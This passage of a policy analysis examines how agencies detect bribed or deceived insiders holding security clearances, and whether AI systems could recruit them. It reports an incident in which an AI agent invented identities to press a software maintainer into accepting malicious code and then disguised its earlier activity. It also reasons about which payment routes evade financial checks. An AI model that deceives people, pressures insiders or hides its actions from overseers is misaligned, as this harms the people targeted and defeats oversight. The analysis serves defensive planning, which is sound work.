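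The FBI arrested him on 29 May 2025, when he delivered a second set of documents. Gokmen (2026), in *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*, reported that he pleaded guilty that August and faced a maximum sentence of life in prison. As in Jonathan Toebbe's case, the FBI had learned of an offer meant for a foreign government.

### Deception about whom the work serves

A deceived worker may have no wish to help a foreign power. Jun Wei Yeo's recruits thought they were writing for clients in Asia. In 2022, Slater, who worked at a military headquarters in Nebraska, shared classified information about the war in Ukraine with someone on a foreign dating site who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, which carries up to ten years in prison (Justice Department, 2025).

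The evidence of this kind of recruitment is in private messages, which vetting staff don't see. Slater was probably required to report the correspondence as personal contact with a foreign national, but a person in love is unlikely to think of a partner as a security matter.

Unlike the other methods, deception may fail once the worker learns who the contact really is. Montes knew whom she was helping and was proud of it, but a worker deceived by a fake consulting firm or girlfriend might stop at once on learning the truth. Agencies could offer a confidential service that checks a contact's identity on request, much as a bank's fraud line checks a suspicious call. To encourage workers to use it, agencies would have to promise that an early question would not in itself start a security inquiry.

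### Monitoring of computer use

Agencies can record what workers search for, open, print and copy on classified systems. These records can reveal misuse whatever the motive, so they are a better defence than financial records against an insider who is not being bribed.

Snowden copied a very large number of files before giving them to journalists in 2013. Bulk copying is the kind of behaviour that monitoring software should detect most easily. The NSA had reportedly not yet installed its latest software at the site in Hawaii where he worked, so his case is better evidence of slow installation than of a flaw in the monitoring method.

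Montes assumed that the DIA could trace her computer use, so she looked only at subjects she could justify as part of her job. She took no documents home. She memorised what she read and typed it up on her own laptop, according to CNN (2016). Monitoring may have limited how widely she searched, but it did little to protect the material she was supposed to read, which after 1993 included the DIA's work on Cuba.

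Laatsch wrote notes by hand at his classified workstation and carried them out in his clothing. A computer log can show that he opened a document but not that he copied it onto paper. Luckey and colleagues similarly conclude that technology alone cannot prevent or detect insider threats. The known cases also make monitoring look less effective than it may be, because a leak stopped early would seldom make the news.

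### Reports by colleagues

Colleagues can notice things that computers don't record. In February 1996, Cuba shot down two aircraft from the Cuban exile group Brothers to the Rescue, and Montes joined the Pentagon team handling the crisis. A colleague heard that she had taken a phone call, become agitated and left early. He also knew that she had arranged a meeting between officials and a think tank the day before the attack, and that the think tank then publicly said the United States shared the blame. He reported his suspicions to the DIA in April.

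A DIA investigator interviewed Montes that November, found her answers satisfactory and could not substantiate the report. By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in the government but thought the agent most likely worked at the CIA. In 2000 the DIA investigator heard about the search, remembered Montes and helped to identify her. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, more than five years after her colleague's report. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General blamed rivalry and indifference for agencies' poor information sharing, but praised the investigation that followed once Montes became a suspect.

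Continuous vetting has made routine interviews much rarer, but in Montes's case they had only helped her look trustworthy. All five colleagues and supervisors whom investigators contacted in 1991 spoke well of her, and her supervisor repeatedly certified that he knew of no security problems. The colleague who distrusted her came forward without being asked.

Teixeira's unit had much clearer evidence. His superiors caught him taking notes on classified material in September 2022 and warned him again in October. The Air Force's inspector general later found that several people knew about his behaviour and failed to tell security officials. He kept posting secrets on the chat platform Discord until the following spring, when documents he had shared with a small group reached the wider internet. Investigators then used Discord's account records to help identify him.

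After the leak, the Defense Department concluded that the overwhelming majority of people with access were trustworthy and ordered tighter procedures for secure rooms, including on electronic devices, ClearanceJobs reported. Those rules are sensible, but they would do little when a supervisor fails to pass on a warning.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In the DIA's version, examiners asked whether the person had engaged in espionage, given secrets to unauthorised people or had unauthorised contact with a foreign government. Unlike a credit check, the test covers unpaid spying directly.

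The problem with the polygraph is its accuracy. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular incident to ask about and very few of the people tested are guilty. The committee illustrated this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies, and it assumed the test was generously accurate.

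| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Honest employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enough to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient enough to spare most honest employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees. Its example also favored the test by assuming one spy per 1,000 employees. With the earlier estimate of 40 spies among four million people, the strict setting would fail about 640,000 honest people and 32 spies, or about 20,000 honest people for each spy. That is about as bad as the earlier estimate of one relevant alert in 18,000.

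Defenders of the polygraph reply that it also deters people and produces confessions. A government commission argued in 1994 that admissions during the test saved the cost of full background investigations. The CIA's medical office told the commission that the tests identified 50 to 75 percent of the most troubled applicants. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the people in four espionage cases, including Jonathan Pollard's, would not have applied for jobs that required a polygraph. Montes knew in 1985 that the DIA, unlike the CIA and the NSA, did not test applicants.

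After 2003, government agencies differed on how widely to use the polygraph. In 2005, the Pentagon's inspector general recommended that the DIA test every applicant for a post with Top Secret access, even though Montes had passed a polygraph while spying. The Department of Energy, which had sponsored the National Academies study, narrowed its own testing in 2006.

The polygraph deters wrongdoing and prompts confessions only when people believe it works, and a pass can give false reassurance about somebody like Montes. It is reasonable as one part of an interview for the most sensitive posts, but agencies should not remove anyone, or clear anyone of suspicion, on the result alone.

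### Whether to monitor belief and private life

The case for watching workers' opinions and private lives more closely rests mainly on the harm unpaid insiders have done. The Cipher Brief's review of an FBI agent's memoir lists Snowden among recent betrayals that greatly damaged national security, and Luckey and colleagues cite official estimates that leaks by insiders have cost billions of dollars. A Defense Department counterintelligence official said of the Montes case, "We only really catch the dumb spies". It is much less clear that unpaid insiders do more harm than paid ones, since Aldrich Ames betrayed the CIA's Soviet sources for money.

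Opinions are also poor evidence of spying. Most of Montes's fellow students and professors shared her view of American policy in Nicaragua, and colleagues who knew her opinions did not think them extreme. If one in ten (an invented share) of the roughly four million clearance holders strongly opposed some foreign policy, that would be 400,000 people. Even if they included all 40 spies from the earlier example, only one in 10,000 of them would be a spy.

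Monitoring opinions can also teach a spy to hide them. When an investigator asked Montes about her loyalty in 1986, she answered that citizens may criticise their government. She later said the interview made her realise she had to be more careful about what she said. An honest analyst might learn the same lesson and stop questioning a mistaken policy, which would make the agency's work worse.

Closer scrutiny of private life could lead workers to hide their problems. A worker who expects a counsellor's notes to reach the security office may avoid counselling, and one who hides a drinking problem or an affair gives a blackmailer something to use. Nobody has measured how many workers avoid help for this reason. But coercion and blackmail usually come to light only if the worker speaks up, so even a modest loss of trust could stop more cases from being reported than the monitoring uncovers.

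Agencies should therefore focus additional monitoring on what workers do with their access, and not on their lawful opinions or medical care. They could still have acted on the report about Montes under this approach. Her colleague mentioned her opposition to American policy, but he also said that she had arranged a meeting and had left her post early during a crisis. An investigator could check both of these without judging her politics.

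## A capable AI recruiter that knows the warning signs

The adjudicative guidelines, the reporting rules and the list of sources checked in continuous vetting are all public. Workers need them to know what to report and how they will be judged. A recruiter can read them too, and a capable AI could do so in minutes. Aldrich Ames made little effort to hide his wealth, but a recruiter that had studied the warning signs would try to avoid causing them.

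### Why a known sign loses value

A warning sign is useful only if it is more common among bribed workers than among honest ones. In the earlier example, a suspicious activity report (SAR) was ten times as likely to appear on a bribed worker, so finding one raised the chance of corruption from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000. If recruiters adapted until SARs were only twice as common among bribed workers, a report would raise the chance to just one in 5,000. Honest workers would still trigger as many alerts, so reviewers would do the same amount of work but find fewer real cases.

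Goodhart's law holds that a statistic becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A recent example is x402, a system that lets software pay for data or computing power in cryptocurrency. Enthusiasts treated its huge number of payments as proof that AI agents had begun to trade on their own. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million of these payments, worth $44.1 million. About 85 percent stayed within groups of linked accounts, and producing the entire count cost only about $356,000 in fees.

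Ling and colleagues also looked for a test that manipulation would not defeat. Regular timing and identical amounts helped little, because legitimate software also pays that way. They relied mainly on whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group, since a sham sale that passed this test would be a real payment.

A recruiter can change the form of a bribe, but the worker still has to receive a request and then misuse their access. Signs of those two steps are the hardest to remove because the crime requires both steps. Financial signs are easier to avoid, so watching for large deposits may catch few people, but it still makes a large bribe harder to pay.

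### The inspection game

Game theorists use a simple model, called the inspection game, to study how people behave when someone may check on them. A worker who has received an offer compares the bribe, B, with the penalty, F, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, p. The worker refuses when:

p × F > B

Suppose a worker considers losing a career and going to prison equivalent to a $1 million loss (all figures in this example are invented). If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the worker refuses any bribe below $100,000. If the chance falls to 1 percent, a recruiter needs to offer only a little over $10,000.

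The agency also has a choice, because inspections cost money. Let q be the share of workers it inspects, d the chance that an inspection exposes a bribe, c the cost of an inspection, and L the loss that the agency avoids by finding a bribed worker. If the agency inspects too rarely, every tempted worker accepts. If it inspects so often that everyone refuses, it can save money by inspecting less. The two sides balance when:

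- Share of workers inspected: q = B ÷ (d × F)
- Share of workers who take a bribe: x = c ÷ (d × L)

The table shows the solution to the game for a bribe of $20,000, a penalty of $1 million, an inspection cost of $500 and an avoided loss of $10 million.

| Chance that an inspection exposes the bribe | Share of workers the agency must inspect | Share of workers who take the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 1 in 10,000 |
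| 20% | 10% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 5% | 40% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2% | 100% | 1 in 400 |
| 1% | Even 100% is not enough | Everyone who receives the offer |

When inspections get worse at finding bribes, the agency has to inspect more people and still ends up with more bribery. In the model, inspection no longer deters anyone once its chance of finding a bribe falls below 2 percent, the ratio of the bribe to the penalty. Continuous vetting has little room to inspect more people because its automated checks already cover every cleared worker. If recruiters learn to avoid those checks, running them more often will help very little.

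Real workers are more honest than the ones in the model. Most would refuse a bribe even if they were certain to get away with it, so the last row describes only people whom money alone could tempt. Those people also act on the risk they perceive, which may be very different from the actual risk. Jinchao Wei took about $12,000 and received a prison sentence of more than 16 years. If he valued that penalty at $1 million, the bribe made sense to him only if he thought his chance of getting caught was below 1.2 percent. An AI recruiter might therefore gain as much by persuading a worker that the risk is small as by reducing it.

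### What AI systems have done so far

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team based mainly at the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI shifted opinions on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

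The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing which persuaders made false claims.

The study makes it plausible that an AI could hold a convincing conversation with a cleared worker, but it didn't test whether an AI could talk anyone into a crime. The researchers asked people in a paid survey to give a few pence to a famous charity, which is far less risky than accepting an offer that could send them to prison. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. A recruiter might therefore have to keep in touch for months, which would give the worker more chances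 to have doubts and report the contact.

The closest known case of an AI putting pressure on an insider happened by accident. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system where AI agents were attempting a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

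Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. But AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs faulty instructions led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and cannot say how likely this behaviour is elsewhere. The agent offered no money and the maintainer had no clearance, but the incident is still good evidence that an AI can choose an insider as a way to reach its goal without anyone suggesting it.

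AI systems have also hired people. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, let one recruit staff for a café. The agent posted the job, read résumés, interviewed applicants by telephone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that an agent called Luna hired two people for the company's San Francisco shop without telling them in their interviews that their boss would be an AI. Luna relied heavily on Andon Labs, which formally employs the staff and gave the agent $100,000 and a corporate card. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker, people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

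RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, offers the same kind of hiring for single tasks. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people whom AI agents can hire for tasks such as inspecting a shopfront or collecting a package. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 offers on the site that February and found a median price of $25. Twelve offers were for gathering or checking information, and one automated series was for telephoning a public library and sending back the answers. Ninety-nine of the offers came through software channels, which people can also use. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including accounts that appeared to be automated, so workers could not tell who was hiring them.

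Later evidence suggests that AI systems still do little of the hiring. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, reviewed 779 offers and found that 87 percent were labeled human and 72 offers were labeled AI, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. He cautioned that the labels can't be confirmed from public data. A man in Budapest earned $70 for holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but an artist had posted the task. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes the site's success as symbolic for now.

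Payment systems for agents are at a similar stage. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted about $52.7 million in x402 payments since May 2025. After removing payments that did not look like genuine purchases, he estimated that AI agents made between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the rest. The average payment was about 26 cents, because x402 is mostly used by software to buy services from other software. The system lets a program pay without a human approving each transaction, but a $500 bribe would be a very unusual use of it.

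AI systems have persuaded, deceived, hired and paid people, but in separate settings and usually with human help. There appears to be no public documented case of an AI bribing a cleared worker. This is only weak reassurance, because some recruits never learn who their client is and governments often conceal how a case began. For now, it is only a reasonable inference that one system could combine these abilities against a cleared worker.

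### What an AI recruiter would still need

An AI needs money to bribe anyone. Hodge estimates that agents move only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402, which would pay three to six recruits at the rate Korbein Schultz received. Luna's budget shows that an AI can have far more if its operator provides it. An AI acting against its operator's wishes would have to spend that money where the operator might see it, or find another source. It would also need accounts with companies that may check their customers' identities, and it would have to convince the worker that it will pay.

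The AI would probably also have to approach many people, since most will refuse. Each refusal gives someone a reason to report it, and agencies can design their rules so that an approach by software counts. Let a be the share of workers who accept and r the share of those refusing who report the approach. If the first report ends the campaign, the chance that the recruiter finds a willing worker before anyone reports it is:

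P(recruit before report) = a ÷ (a + (1 − a) × r)

Suppose 1 percent of workers accept and 10 percent of those who refuse report the approach. A recruiter who keeps approaching workers then has about a 9 percent chance of recruiting one before being reported. If better persuasion tripled the acceptance rate, much as the AI tripled the canvassers' effect on donations, the chance would rise to 24 percent. Tripling the reporting rate to 30 percent would bring it back to 9 percent. An agency can therefore offset a more persuasive recruiter by getting more of its honest workers to report approaches.

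This calculation rests on the weak assumption that one report ends the campaign. The agent in AISI's incident considered returning under another name, and software can invent a new identity with almost no effort. Blocking one account achieves little unless the agency can recognise the next approach by the questions it contains.

### Three payments through the detection chain

The table follows three bribes through the six steps of the detection chain. The first is a $50,000 deposit in the worker's own bank account, the second is 14 platform payments of $1,000 each, and the third is a reward promised for after retirement. All the percentages are assumptions. Only the 30 percent is even loosely based on data, which is the share of the FBI's public corruption investigations linked to bank reports.

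| Step | Large bank deposit | Small platform payments | Promised later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record made before the harm | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Record held | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Record lawfully available | 30% | 3% | 20% |
| Alert raised | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Alert reviewed correctly | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Action taken in time | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of catching the worker | 6.8% | 0.15% | 0.045% |
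| Chance if the weakest step never failed | 22.5% | 5.1% | 2.3% |

For both the deposit and the platform payments, the limiting step is whether the record is lawfully available. For the promised reward, it is the first step, whether a record is made at all. Doubling the chance of success at any step doubles the final chance of catching the worker, but a step that already works half the time can at most double. For the platform payments, perfect review of alerts would raise the final chance only from 0.15 to 0.77 percent.

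In the inspection game with a penalty of $1 million, a 6.8 percent chance of getting caught outweighs any bribe below about $68,000, so a worker who knew the odds would refuse the $50,000 deposit. A 0.15 percent chance outweighs only bribes below about $1,500, so the same worker would accept $14,000 in small payments. Financial checks can therefore deter one kind of bribe and have almost no effect on another, and a recruiter who understands the checks will choose the second. Agencies should judge the programme by the kind of payment it is least likely to detect, not by its average performance.

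The promised reward is the least likely to be detected, but an unknown AI would struggle to make a worker believe in it. The AI would therefore most likely choose small early payments.

Other kinds of detection would change the result much more than better financial checks. Suppose that computer logs, colleagues and reports of approaches together give an independent 10 percent chance of catching the worker, however the recruiter pays. The total chance rises to about 16 percent for the deposit and 10 percent for the other two bribes. The worker would then refuse anything below about $100,000 in all three cases.

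### Alerts that take days and acts that take minutes

Whether the sixth step, acting in time, is possible depends on what the recruiter wants done. Connecting a device or opening a door might take ten minutes. The Department of Homeland Security reported taking an average of 13 days to review an alert. A case that needs investigation and a formal decision could take around 100 days, not counting any wait in DCSA's growing queue. An alert can therefore help prevent a single harmful act only if the payment comes well before it.

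A slower process can still limit the damage when a worker sells secrets for months or years. Schultz took payments for about 22 months. If his first payment had raised an alert and he had lost access 100 days later, he would have had to stop about 19 months earlier.

The AISI incident suggests how fast a response can be when monitoring covers the activity itself. The agents' unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, the security alert came on the 28th, and staff isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They could stop every run at once because doing so harmed no one's career. An agency can't suspend people so freely, but it can put similar controls on the most dangerous actions. A rule that two people must be present to open a vault or change a critical system gives protection during the ten minutes when the damage could be done. The recruiter would then need a second worker, who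 might report the first.

### How to test the programme

To measure the share of workers who report an approach, agencies could send them decoy offers that look like a recruiter's. If 1,000 workers received one and 150 reported it, the reporting rate would be 15 percent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Agencies could then compare the rate across sites or after different kinds of training.

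Decoys also deter workers from accepting real bribes. Suppose that 5 percent of the offers reaching workers are decoys and that anyone who accepts one gets caught. For the platform payments, the total chance of getting caught through a decoy or a financial check rises from 0.15 percent to about 5.1 percent, and the smallest tempting bribe rises from about $1,500 to $51,000. Few decoys are needed because real offers are rare. If 1,000 workers a year received real offers (an invented number), 53 decoys would be enough. The workforce would have to know that decoys exist, and any recruiter would learn it too, which helps because every genuine offer would become a little less believable.

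The main objection to testing workers with decoy recruiters is that the government would be tempting its own employees. In the Toebbe and Laatsch cases, both men had made the first move before FBI agents posed as foreign buyers. With a decoy, the agency makes the first move, so it could catch someone who would never have met a real recruiter. Decoys could also damage the trust that reporting depends on, or give a guilty worker the excuse that he thought a real offer was a test. Agencies can reduce these problems by limiting most decoys to ambiguous first messages and responding to failures with training. A decoy that asks for an obviously harmful act should need approval from outside the security office. Whether a worker reported an offer promptly should settle whether he thought it was a test.

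Agencies can plant records to test the automated checks and the reviewers. In addition to the rebuilt financial histories of convicted spies proposed earlier, they should plant invented cases that resemble newer methods, such as small payments from an unknown client, because the old histories don't show how a recruiter who has learned from those spies' mistakes would operate. The records could belong to fictitious workers, so no real person would come under suspicion. If reviewers missed all of 100 planted cases, the agency could be about 95 percent confident that they catch fewer than 3 percent of cases like these. Agencies would need to replace the cases regularly, because reviewers would otherwise learn to recognise planted records rather than signs of bribery.

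### Reviews that a recruiter cannot predict

Knowing the warning signs doesn't help a recruiter protect a bribed worker from a random financial review, because the review doesn't depend on any sign. Suppose an agency fully reviewed 1 percent of cleared workers each year, and each review of a bribed worker had a 50 percent chance of exposing the bribe. A bribed worker would face an extra 0.5 percent chance of detection each year, or about 5 percent over ten years. With roughly four million clearance holders, the agency would conduct 40,000 reviews a year, which would cost $20 million at $500 each.

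The 50 percent figure is generous for small payments. As with the earlier proposal for checking bank statements, it makes sense to begin with the people who already file financial disclosure forms. Reviewing 10 percent of them each year would give ten times the deterrence in the posts where a bribe could do the most damage.

Random reviews would also help to show how common bribery is, which alerts can't do because they miss everyone who doesn't trigger one. If 40,000 random reviews found no bribed workers, and each had a 50 percent chance of exposing one, the true rate would probably be below 1.5 in 10,000. That limit is still 15 times Taylor and Snow's estimate, but it would be based on evidence.

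Some detection rules can stay secret even though the guidelines are public. Workers need to know that unexplained affluence is a concern, but not the exact amount or combination of records that raises an alert. This secrecy is fair if it covers only how officials choose cases to examine. A decision to remove a clearance must rest on facts the worker can see and dispute. Secrecy has limited value, though, because the people who run the system know the rules and may be corrupt. Nathan Laatsch, for example, worked in the office that looks for insider threats. Agencies should therefore change the rules from time to time and check that the new rules still find the planted cases.

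### Checks on the payer

A company that deals with the recruiter may see one client approach many people and can act on the client's questions before anyone accepts money.

An AI developer is best placed to detect and stop such recruitment when the model runs on the developer's own computers. The developer could look for agents that offer strangers money for access to a protected site or information about it, block the messages and preserve the record. These controls work only while they are on and someone is watching, as the AISI incident showed. Developers also have little control over models that other people run on their own machines, so other checks are needed.

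Hiring platforms can check tasks before workers see them. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules on their 303 offers. The rules flagged 52, and by their count only one of those was harmless. This probably overstates how well the rules would work, because they wrote them after classifying the same offers. Their counts also seem inconsistent, since they report 51 correct flags but place only about 35 offers in their categories of abuse. Rules that look for particular words will become less effective as posters adapt. Verifying who is paying and labeling automated clients accurately would stay effective for longer, because neither depends on how the request is worded.

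RentAHuman's terms already make the client responsible for what its agent does, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, and the site can hold the client's money until the worker finishes. Whoever holds the money could refuse to accept the task, or to release the payment, until it knows who the client is. This would be a small burden for an honest business, which would only have to identify itself once.

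Payment companies and exchanges can also check the payer, though the newer systems make this harder. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes card standards for AI agents that build on existing fraud and authorisation checks. With x402, declaring who owns an agent is voluntary, nobody verifies the declarations, and no human reviews each payment. Hodge points out that the payments are also too small for controls based on value and too numerous for controls based on count. An exchange could instead look for one funding source that pays many unrelated people, then ask its owner to explain the payments.

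Somebody has to be legally responsible for asking who is behind an AI agent that pays people. Participants in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) warned that nobody can assign responsibility until it is clear which service and which company the rules cover. Regulators could start with the company that turns an agent's funds into money a worker can spend. That company already has a customer at each end of the payment, and it can delay the payout while it finds out who is behind the agent.
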